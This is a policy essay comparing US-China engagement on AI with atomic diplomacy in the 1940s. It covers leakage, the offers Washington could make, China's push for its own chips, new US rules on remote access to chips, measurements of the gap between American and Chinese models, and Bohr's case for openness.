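The claim is true of knowledge, but it compares AI methods with atomic factories, even though atomic knowledge leaked too, within months or a few years. AI differs in that rivals can also copy much of the finished product if the developer has released it or failed to guard it.

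### Ord's argument about safety work

Ord warns against putting off safety work because atomic secrets leaked so quickly. The Soviets learned the key British and American ideas roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime secrecy. An AI developer as secure as Los Alamos would probably leak at a similar rate. Its rivals would then be just behind, so a developer that planned to use its lead to solve safety and control shortly before AI reached general intelligence would have almost no time to do so.

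Ord considers the objection that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and that they had unusual help from Communist sympathisers. He accepts that the objection has some merit, but guesses that spying will remain effective. He adds that a belief in open technology might motivate leakers today as communism did then.

His range may also be too short. By his own account, the Americans worked out in May 1940 that a reactor could make bomb material. It took the Soviets almost three years, until March 1943, to learn this through espionage.

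A bigger weakness in Ord's argument is the assumption that rivals will be close behind if ideas leak. The Soviets often got the ideas quickly but were still four years behind because they lacked uranium and factories. An AI developer with far more compute than its rivals might likewise still have some time for safety work even if all its methods leaked. But it could lose that time immediately if someone stole its model weights. Since no developer can be sure how much time it will have, Ord's advice to start early is sound even if rivals are further behind than he expects.

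Ord's argument favours early engagement aimed at mutual restraint. A developer that expects leaks to keep its rivals close cannot safely stop for long on its own, so its government has a reason to ask the rival's government to slow down as well. Those leaks also leave the developer's government with less knowledge to offer.

### What is left to offer

Leakage spoils an offer if the rival could get the same thing by copying, spying or waiting a few months. Four possible American offers survive this test:

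- Access to chips, because Beijing cannot copy a chip as it can a file. Washington could also supply them in stages and stop if China broke its word, whereas it could never take back a method. But every chip would help China catch up, and the offer is worth something only if China wants American chips.
- Restraint, because spies can steal a model but cannot make its developer hold back. Leaks even add to the value of restraint, since a dangerous ability that nobody develops cannot leak to criminals or to a third country. The commitment problem remains, because Beijing would have to believe the promise.
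- Incident warnings, because a developer usually knows first that it has lost control of a model. A spy might report the same incident, but Beijing would have to work out whether the report was true, possibly too late to act. A warning can also be useful without explaining how the developer built the model.
- Recognition, because only Washington can decide to treat Beijing as an equal in setting rules for AI. It gives away no technology, though an American president might pay a political price for it at home.

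Other offers lose most or all of their value:

- Published research and open-weight models, which China already has.
- Unpublished methods, which are worth only the months that China would save by not having to discover or steal them.
- Access to models that are on sale to the public, since Chinese developers already get it through intermediaries. Legal access would become more valuable if American companies got better at shutting them out.

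The weights of models that American companies have withheld are still valuable because, as far as anyone knows, they have not leaked. But handing them over would mean giving up much of the lead, and even the boldest proposals of 1944 and 1945 did not begin by offering finished bombs.

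## Is China as committed to its own AI and chips as Stalin was to the bomb?

Since 2025, Chinese officials have pressed Chinese companies not to buy the American chips available to them, so Washington has less to gain by offering chips in a deal. Stalin likewise preferred a Soviet bomb to any American promise. If China's leaders feel the same way about AI and chips, they will probably refuse any deal that requires them to stop building their own. Their drive for self-reliance is older and much broader than Stalin's bomb programme was, but they have been less willing than he was to sacrifice other goals for it.

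### The party's plans and the state's money

In 2014, China set up a national fund of about 139 billion yuan to invest in chip companies. It added phases of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion yuan (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. Together, the three phases equal about 0.5% of one year's economic output. Local governments, state banks and tax breaks add much more, but nobody has a reliable total.

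The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI in October 2018 and its second in April 2025. At the second, Xi told his colleagues to "persist in being self-reliant" and to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also said China had to "face disparities head-on", in effect admitting that it was behind.

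The current five-year plan, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and five other fields, including machine tools and advanced materials. It calls for high-performance AI chips, feasibility studies for enormous computing clusters, and more government purchases of domestic technology. It gives only half a sentence to "exploring pathways towards general AI", but a whole chapter to the use of AI in factories, schools, hospitals, shops and government offices.

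### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

China's best-known AI chips are the Ascend series, designed by the telecommunications company Huawei. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. Huawei also presented a design for linking a million processors, and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the Ascend 960 goes on sale in 2027 and that Huawei's chips still trail the best from the American company Nvidia.

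Chinese chips now seem to dominate China's market. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the autumn of 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reported that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, were both likely to gain a much larger share of the AI server market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported analysts' forecast that Chinese suppliers would eventually hold 90% of the market.

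Market share is a poor measure of production, though. If Nvidia sells almost nothing in China, Huawei can lead the market while making far fewer chips than Chinese companies want. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has surely increased its output since then, but its admission suggests the shortage continues.

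Beijing caused part of Nvidia's decline in China. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with American rules. Washington stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the chip, and officials urged companies to avoid it. Biden administration officials had estimated that without the H20, Chinese companies would pay three to six times as much to run advanced models, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The same article quotes Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, who thought Beijing was using uncertainty about its rules to create "a captive market" large enough to buy every chip Huawei could make. But Beijing still let companies buy H20s to meet demand that Huawei could not, and Heim took this as a sign that Chinese chips "remain inadequate".

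In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's more powerful H200. Fortune (2026) reported that within weeks Chinese officials had asked some technology companies to halt their orders. Officials also considered a quota requiring buyers of Nvidia chips to buy Chinese ones too. The Decoder (2026) reported that they then told companies to buy the H200 only when "necessary", without defining the word. Tom's Hardware cited a claim that customs officers had orders to block the chip altogether. Beijing did not publicly confirm any of this at the time, and other reports that month suggested it would soon approve some imports.

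Ten months later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s". He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported.

### Rented chips and the restrictions of November 2026

Bessent's remark does not show that Chinese companies can do without American chips, because they had another way to use them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, rents Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect it of illegally diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports Congressman Michael Lawler's complaint that export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company that could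 rent Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia had less reason to order H200s and annoy its own government.

On 16 November 2026 Washington moved to close this gap. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later and makes three main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.
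- Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment.
- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to get foreign factories to make advanced chips for them.

The first change covers every country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but China is the main target. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

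The Bureau of Industry and Security belongs to the Commerce Department, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the American side of the AI dialogue, so his Chinese counterparts are discussing AI risks with the department that has just cut off much of China's rented computing power.

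The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. If Chinese orders for the H200 rise around then, rented chips had probably been keeping them low. If orders stay low, Beijing's pressure and the progress of Chinese chips will look like better explanations.

### How the two drives compare

| | Stalin's bomb | China's AI and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Escaping American pressure, and great-power status | Economic growth, military strength and independence from foreign suppliers |
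| Cost | More than 600,000 people by 1951, many of them prisoners, in a country ruined by war | Heavy state investment and dearer computing, in a growing economy |
| Secrecy | Nearly total, including the first test | Published plans, product launches and open-weight models, but secret military work |
| Private firms | None | Do most of the work |
| Dependence on imports | Short of uranium until it found ore in Germany | Short of advanced chips and the machines that make them |
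| Willingness to talk | One exchange with Washington about the bomb in the ten months after Hiroshima | Government talks since 2024, and a new international organisation |

Stalin wanted a single weapon, while China's leaders want AI for many purposes, including economic growth, so they would lose more from a general halt. In 2025 China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a government that wants AI mainly for hospitals and factories could give up some dangerous military or biological uses and keep most of what it values. Stalin could not make a similar concession, because Washington wanted to control the weapon itself, which was what he was after.

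The role of private companies is probably the biggest difference. China's AI developers would often prefer Nvidia's chips because better chips help them compete, whereas nobody in the Soviet programme would have preferred to buy American plutonium. The developers' interests conflict with Huawei's, so Beijing has to weigh one industry against the other. The Decoder suggests that officials left "necessary" undefined so that they could relax the rule if Chinese models fell too far behind. Beijing has raised its companies' computing costs but, unlike Stalin, has so far avoided imposing the full burden of self-reliance.

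The two countries' shortages also differ. The Soviets eventually found the uranium they lacked, but China is short of chipmaking machines, which it has to build or buy, mostly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Tang reports that senators want to compel the Dutch and Japanese governments to match American restrictions. China's dependence on these suppliers gives Washington and its allies leverage over its programme that nobody had over Stalin's once he had his ore. It also gives Beijing a strong reason to make the machines itself.

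China has been far more willing than Stalin was to discuss its technology with other governments. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for a common system for testing AI risks, sharing of threat information, and emergency response arrangements. At the same time its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The five-year plan adopted the idea, and China and 28 other countries founded the organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan.

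This is good evidence that Beijing wants to talk about AI, but weaker evidence that it would accept limits. The organisation's stated aims are that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and none of these requires members to limit what they do. Stalin and Molotov were similarly most flexible about inspection when they could veto it. Xi also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mostly a benefit for poorer countries. The 2025 action plan had supported a central role for the United Nations, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the new body is outside the UN system. In the five-year plan, the organisation appears beside an AI platform for the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas investment. Beijing seems to want both safer AI and more customers for Chinese AI.

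### Can Washington engage a rival that is determined to build?

Talks can be worthwhile even with a government that has made up its mind to build. Stalin was determined to have the bomb, but his successors accepted limits on nuclear weapons. In 1963 Moscow agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and accepted the first limits on its own missiles in 1972.

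China's nuclear history is similar. Beijing denounced the 1963 test ban as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the next year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

These cases only partly support the argument for early engagement, because both governments accepted limits only after they had built the bomb. Moscow signed its first major nuclear limit fourteen years after its first test, and Beijing joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty-eight years after its own. The limits also left them most of what they had wanted. For example, the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so both superpowers could keep developing new warheads.

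A rival's determination therefore rules out only some agreements. Beijing would almost certainly refuse to stop developing AI or making chips. It has already accepted a channel for AI incidents, which does not hinder its programme. A mutual ban on one especially dangerous use of AI would be harder for Beijing to accept than the channel but easier than a halt, and the nuclear record is little help in judging whether it would agree. Neither Moscow nor Beijing accepted a comparable nuclear ban before it had the bomb, but Washington never made either of them a serious private offer of one.

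### Did American controls cause the drive?

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many machines for making them. Critics of export controls often blame this ban for China's determination to make its own chips. If they are right, lifting the controls might weaken that determination.

China's drive for its own AI and chips began before October 2022. The national chip fund dates from 2014, and in 2015 the government's Made in China 2025 programme set a goal of meeting 70% of the country's chip needs by 2025, but China missed it. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, China had also published a national AI plan with targets up to 2030 before the Politburo's 2018 session. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018.

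But American pressure began before October 2022, so that is the wrong date to test. Washington cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American parts for three months in 2018, restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. Anything Beijing did between 2018 and 2022 could have been a response to those measures. The chip fund, the 2015 goal and the national AI plan all came before them, so the recent controls did not start China's drive for its own AI and chips.

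The export controls probably sped up China's chip effort. Caixin Global (2025) credits them with spurring Huawei and Cambricon to develop more chips. The third phase of China's chip fund, the first since October 2022, was slightly larger than the first two combined. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Beijing had added money every five years and the second phase was already 47% larger than the first. The third was 69% larger than the second.

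US export controls changed companies' behaviour more than the party's goals. The party had wanted Chinese chips for years, but AI developers bought Nvidia's because they were better and easier to program. Once Washington blocked sales of the best ones, those developers had to help Huawei make its chips work. Hiroshima similarly sped up a Soviet bomb programme that already existed.

Washington allowed sales of the H20 in the summer of 2025 and the H200 that December, and both times Beijing pushed its companies towards Chinese chips. So lifting more controls would probably not end China's drive for its own chips now, whatever started it. One reason may be that the United States had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. A company that builds its products around American chips has to worry that this president or the next will stop the supply. This is the commitment problem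 again, and it makes chips a weaker offer than they first appear, because Washington cannot easily promise to keep selling them.

### What Beijing wants from the talks

Sceptics suspect that Beijing uses AI talks mainly to win relief from American controls, and they have some grounds, since the Chinese side has complained about the controls in both official and unofficial talks. Good relations may already have brought some relief. Tang reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Beijing believes that friendly summits slow American enforcement, it has a reason to keep talking whether or not it fears AI.

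This suspicion could be right even though Beijing has been reluctant to buy the H200, because Beijing may badly want a different kind of relief from export controls. A country trying to make its own chips needs chipmaking machines more than it needs Nvidia's second-best product, and Washington has not offered those machines.

Chinese leaders also show signs of real concern about AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The five-year plan includes all three. Xi was addressing his own colleagues about Chinese policy, so he had little reason to feign worry for Washington's benefit. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that views of AI safety among China's elite were changing quickly, as leading scientists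 and policy advisers took extreme risks more seriously.

It is less clear how much of this concern is about losing control of AI. At the Politburo session, Xi said he wanted AI itself to be safe and "controllable", but he also wanted chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning free of foreign suppliers. The specific harms the five-year plan promises to crack down on are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Xi expressed the broader fear most clearly at Shenzhen, where he said that AI must always remain under human control, but this statement commits China to nothing specific.

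Beijing continued the talks after Washington tightened the rules, which suggests that it may want more than relief. Two days after the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to work together more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), and he met Trump the next day. But Xi had other reasons to continue, because he was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust.

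Washington could learn more by proposing something that would make both countries safer but give China no chips, such as a shared definition of a serious AI incident. A government that mainly wanted relief from export controls would have little reason to reply quickly. A slow reply would prove little, since Beijing might also stall out of caution or bureaucratic habit, but a quick and detailed one would be hard to explain as a bid for chips.

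## Is the American lead in AI large and steady enough to resemble 1945?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later. Recent estimates put the best Chinese AI models two to eight months behind the best American ones, and the Chinese models can do most of the same things, though less well. The American lead in AI is much shorter than its lead in 1945, which lowers the value of any knowledge Washington could offer. It is less clear whether the shorter lead also makes a deal on restraint easier.

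### American guesses about the Soviet bomb

Nobody in 1945 knew that the monopoly would last 49 months. Gordin collects the predictions that Americans made at the time, most of which were too long:

| Who and when | Predicted wait for a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | Six years | 2 years too long |
| General Leslie Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 11 to 16 years too long |
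| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps two years | Nearly 2 years too short |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | Five years | About 2 years too long |
| Arthur Compton, physicist, May 1948 | At least four years, perhaps more than 20 | At least 2½ years too long |
| CIA, September 1948 | Until mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1 to 4 years too long |

Groves made the worst guess, even though he knew more secrets than the other forecasters. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build the necessary plants. Shortages of uranium and industrial capacity did hold the Soviets back, but Groves underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin could force a poor country to overcome them. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than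 the others did. The physicists came closer partly because they respected their Soviet colleagues and thought of the bomb mainly as a physics problem.

Gordin also points out that forecasters rarely explained whether "having a bomb" meant having a design, a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. Many people said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1949.

AI researchers can avoid some of this guesswork, because Chinese and American companies both sell their models and anyone can test them. The tests show how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have reached now. But American officials want to know how long China will take to match today's best American model. That still requires a forecast, because the two intervals are equal only if the gap stays the same.

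### How researchers measure the gap

Many studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the results give a rough idea of the gap between the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

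The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model came out. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). China was 52 days behind on that date, which makes more sense to use when comparing countries.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds a larger gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI borrows its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability:

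p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and the function σ turns the difference between them into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compared the abilities of Chinese and American models over time.

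DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025, which puts it six months behind.

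Several groups have measured the gap in cybersecurity separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed in its tests like closed models from four to seven months earlier. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from Epoch AI and reported a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

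The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. They also report that the amount the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that pace, it would need nearly three doublings, or about 26 months, to reach the current American total. This estimate is rough because export controls could slow China down and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. But it suggests the American lead in compute is closer to the 49 months of the 1940s than the lead in models is.

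### What the measurements miss

Estimates of how far behind a single model is can differ by a factor of four. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also puts it about two months behind, using a public index.

One likely reason is that developers train their models to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot study in advance. On CAISI's own private test of rewriting programs in other languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

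But training for public tests cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on a public set of difficult hacking challenges, solving 32% of them while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. It may be worse at long tasks with many steps. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, but it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked them to make the Chinese model look bad.

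The gap also varies with the ability tested. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, but these tests are now too easy to separate the best models. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how a list of benchmarks can mislead. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The British and American governments then jointly tested its hacking abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American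 models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is a poor guide to how many months it represents. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8% below the leading American model in December and three months behind. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 12% below and six months behind, so a gap four percentage points wider corresponded to twice the delay.

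The largest omission may be models that companies have not released to the public. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it had access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. On a test of building cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best publicly available American model in the comparison scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. A comparison of only public models would have missed almost half of the American lead on this test. Chinese companies may also have better models that they have not released.

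A rival can also be dangerous while it is still behind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders against such attacks need to know what a Chinese model can do, even if a better American model exists.

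### How the gap has moved since 2023

In 2023 the leading open-weight model was American. SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama 2, released that summer, as the first open model to approach the best closed ones. By December 2024 the best open-weight model was DeepSeek's V3, but it only matched a closed model from almost ten months earlier. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released the next month, just over four months (130 days) behind. The two figures come from different indexes, but a single Chinese release seems to have roughly halved the gap.

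The gap has followed no steady trend since then. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on release in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

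China came closest to catching up in October 2026, when Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of well-known models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index.

American companies have repeatedly restored their lead by releasing something better. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Advocates of early engagement who argue that the lead will not last therefore need to distinguish any particular American advantage, which has tended to disappear within months, from the overall lead, which could remain at a few months for years.

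### What knowledge is worth when the gap is short

The table below applies the earlier formula for an offer of knowledge to these gaps, again assuming that American research would halve the rival's wait and that each month is worth $1 billion.

| Gap | Length | Value of the offer | Share of the 1945 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, from the first American test | 49 months | $24.5 billion | 100% |
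| Best public AI models, December 2026 | 3 months | $1.5 billion | 6% |
| AI for cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6.5 months | $3.25 billion | 13% |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | 8 months | $4 billion | 16% |

Even with the largest measured gap in AI, the offer is worth less than a fifth of what it was worth in 1945. For a three-month gap to match the 1945 offer, each month of lead would have to be worth sixteen times as much as it was then.

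The 1945 figure is probably much too high because Stalin's spies had already sent him most of the science. If American research had saved him only three months, the offer would have been worth $3 billion, just twice as much as the offer for a three-month gap in AI.

Chips would be a better offer to China than research. On these assumptions, halving a 26-month gap in compute would be worth $13 billion, although Beijing may not value American chips that highly.

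### Does near parity make agreement easier?

None of this affects the value of mutual restraint, which rivals might find easier to agree on when they are nearly equal. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), RAND researchers whose work Hatz reviews, draw this lesson from two nuclear negotiations. They conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what would keep them stable and what they would gain from restraint.

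The dates fit this argument, but they also show that vulnerability alone was not enough. The treaty came nineteen years after the first Soviet test and several years after both countries had built missiles that could reach the other. The closest equivalent for AI would be a US–China agreement to stop dangerous models from spreading to others, a much less demanding step than a mutual halt. Such an agreement would still be hard for China to accept, because its leading companies publish their models' weights.

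Two rivals can be vulnerable to each other without being equally strong. For most of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, but it could still do unacceptable damage if attacked. The same could be true of countries with unequal AI models, while countries with equally good models might have no comparable way to deter each other. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) in which each side could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, and that threat would deter both from trying to dominate. A country could make the threat even if its models were a year behind.

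The United States and China are nearly equal only in their models. With about seven times as much computing power, the United States could run many more copies of an equally good model. An agreement that froze models at their current level would preserve that advantage, and Beijing might object to it for the same reason Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan.

Studies of technology races give another reason for caution. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, combined ideas from nuclear arms races and patent races. In their model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can sometimes increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

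A close race can be dangerous because it leaves the leader less time for testing. Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of testing reduces this by 1 percentage point. A developer with an eight-month lead could cut the chance to 2% before a rival that skipped testing caught up, while a developer with a two-month lead could cut it only to 8%. A rival two months behind would also be more tempted to skip testing than one eight months behind, because doing so could put it in front.

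Near parity therefore gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but also more reason to break one. If the United States and China agreed to stop improving their models and China secretly continued at its previous speed, it would close a three-month gap in three months, while a gap as long as the one in 1945 would take four years. With the shorter gap, inspectors would have to detect cheating within weeks, which makes the transparency–security trade-off harder to resolve.

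The two governments may not even agree on how close they are. Besides the commitment problem, Fearon argues that states can fail to reach bargains because they have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. American officials can ask companies about unreleased models, while Beijing mostly sees the public ones, and a prominent index of public models ranked a Chinese model second in October 2026. Washington might therefore expect terms that reflect a lead, while Beijing expects to negotiate as an equal. Washington could demonstrate its best models to settle the matter, but that would reveal what they can do and might spur China to work faster. American officials could also be wrong about the gap, as Groves was.

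## Should early talks share science or discuss risks?

Early talks about AI could take two forms. In a scientific exchange, the United States and China would share research and open their laboratories to each other, so that neither could easily hide dangerous work. In a risk dialogue, like the one the two governments agreed on in September 2026, they would discuss dangers but keep their methods secret. Bohr's plan for the bomb would have begun with a risk dialogue and ended in an exchange far more open than anything Washington or Beijing has proposed for AI.

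### Bohr's open world

Bohr took his idea of openness from science. Physicists compete hard for discoveries, but they had learned that openness is the most efficient way to make progress, according to the programme of a 2025 University of Copenhagen conference on his ideas. Bohr thought openness could also reveal much of what inspectors would otherwise have to find. Inspectors in a closed country have to find the one building where people are secretly making plutonium. A secret programme would be much harder to hide in an open country, because foreigners would already know who was working on what and what each large factory made.

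Bohr added in March 1945 that control should work well if inspectors had the right to look, because making bomb material took such distinctive efforts. He proposed a standing committee of experts to follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. His July 1944 memorandum suggested that scientists could help start the process, since friendships between scientists of different countries might allow "preliminary and non-committal contact".

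Bohr kept pressing for openness after the war. He was unhappy that the State Department's 1946 report on international control did not make openness central. In 1948 he urged George Marshall, then Secretary of State, to offer Moscow mutual openness without waiting for an agreement on atomic energy. He thought the countries that had pioneered the technology should make the offer because they had valuable information to give. Even a refusal would help, he argued, because it would show that the other side lacked confidence in its own cause. Marshall did not make the offer, and Bohr published his open letter to the United Nations in June 1950.

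Bohr himself was one of several reasons for officials' distrust. In April 1944 the Soviet embassy in London passed him a letter from Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist he knew well, inviting him to Russia. Bohr sent a friendly but cautious reply. After meeting Roosevelt that August, he wrote the President a note saying that scientists who knew one another could help prepare the ground for statesmen. In the talk that Meade edited, Oppenheimer said this note "may have had unhappy consequences". When Churchill complained to Cherwell about Bohr that September, he mentioned Bohr's correspondence with a Russian professor. Churchill saw such friendships as a security risk. His worry had some basis, since Beria sent a physicist to question Bohr in 1945, though Bohr told him nothing secret.

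Openness would also have ended military secrecy. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that American officers at the United Nations said the Baruch Plan would leave no military secrets if it came into force. That plan put less weight on openness than Bohr wanted, so Bohr's approach would have involved a severe trade-off between transparency and security. Governments would have found his guarantee of common security reassuring only if they believed it.

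Openness would have required the Soviet Union to change more than the United States. Bohr admitted in 1950 that it would demand more of countries building new societies "in temporary seclusion". He had told Marshall that it would let people compare social conditions in every country. Stalin could reasonably have seen that as a threat to his rule. Bohr's open letter did not appear in Russian until October 1985 (Suvorov 1985, *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*).

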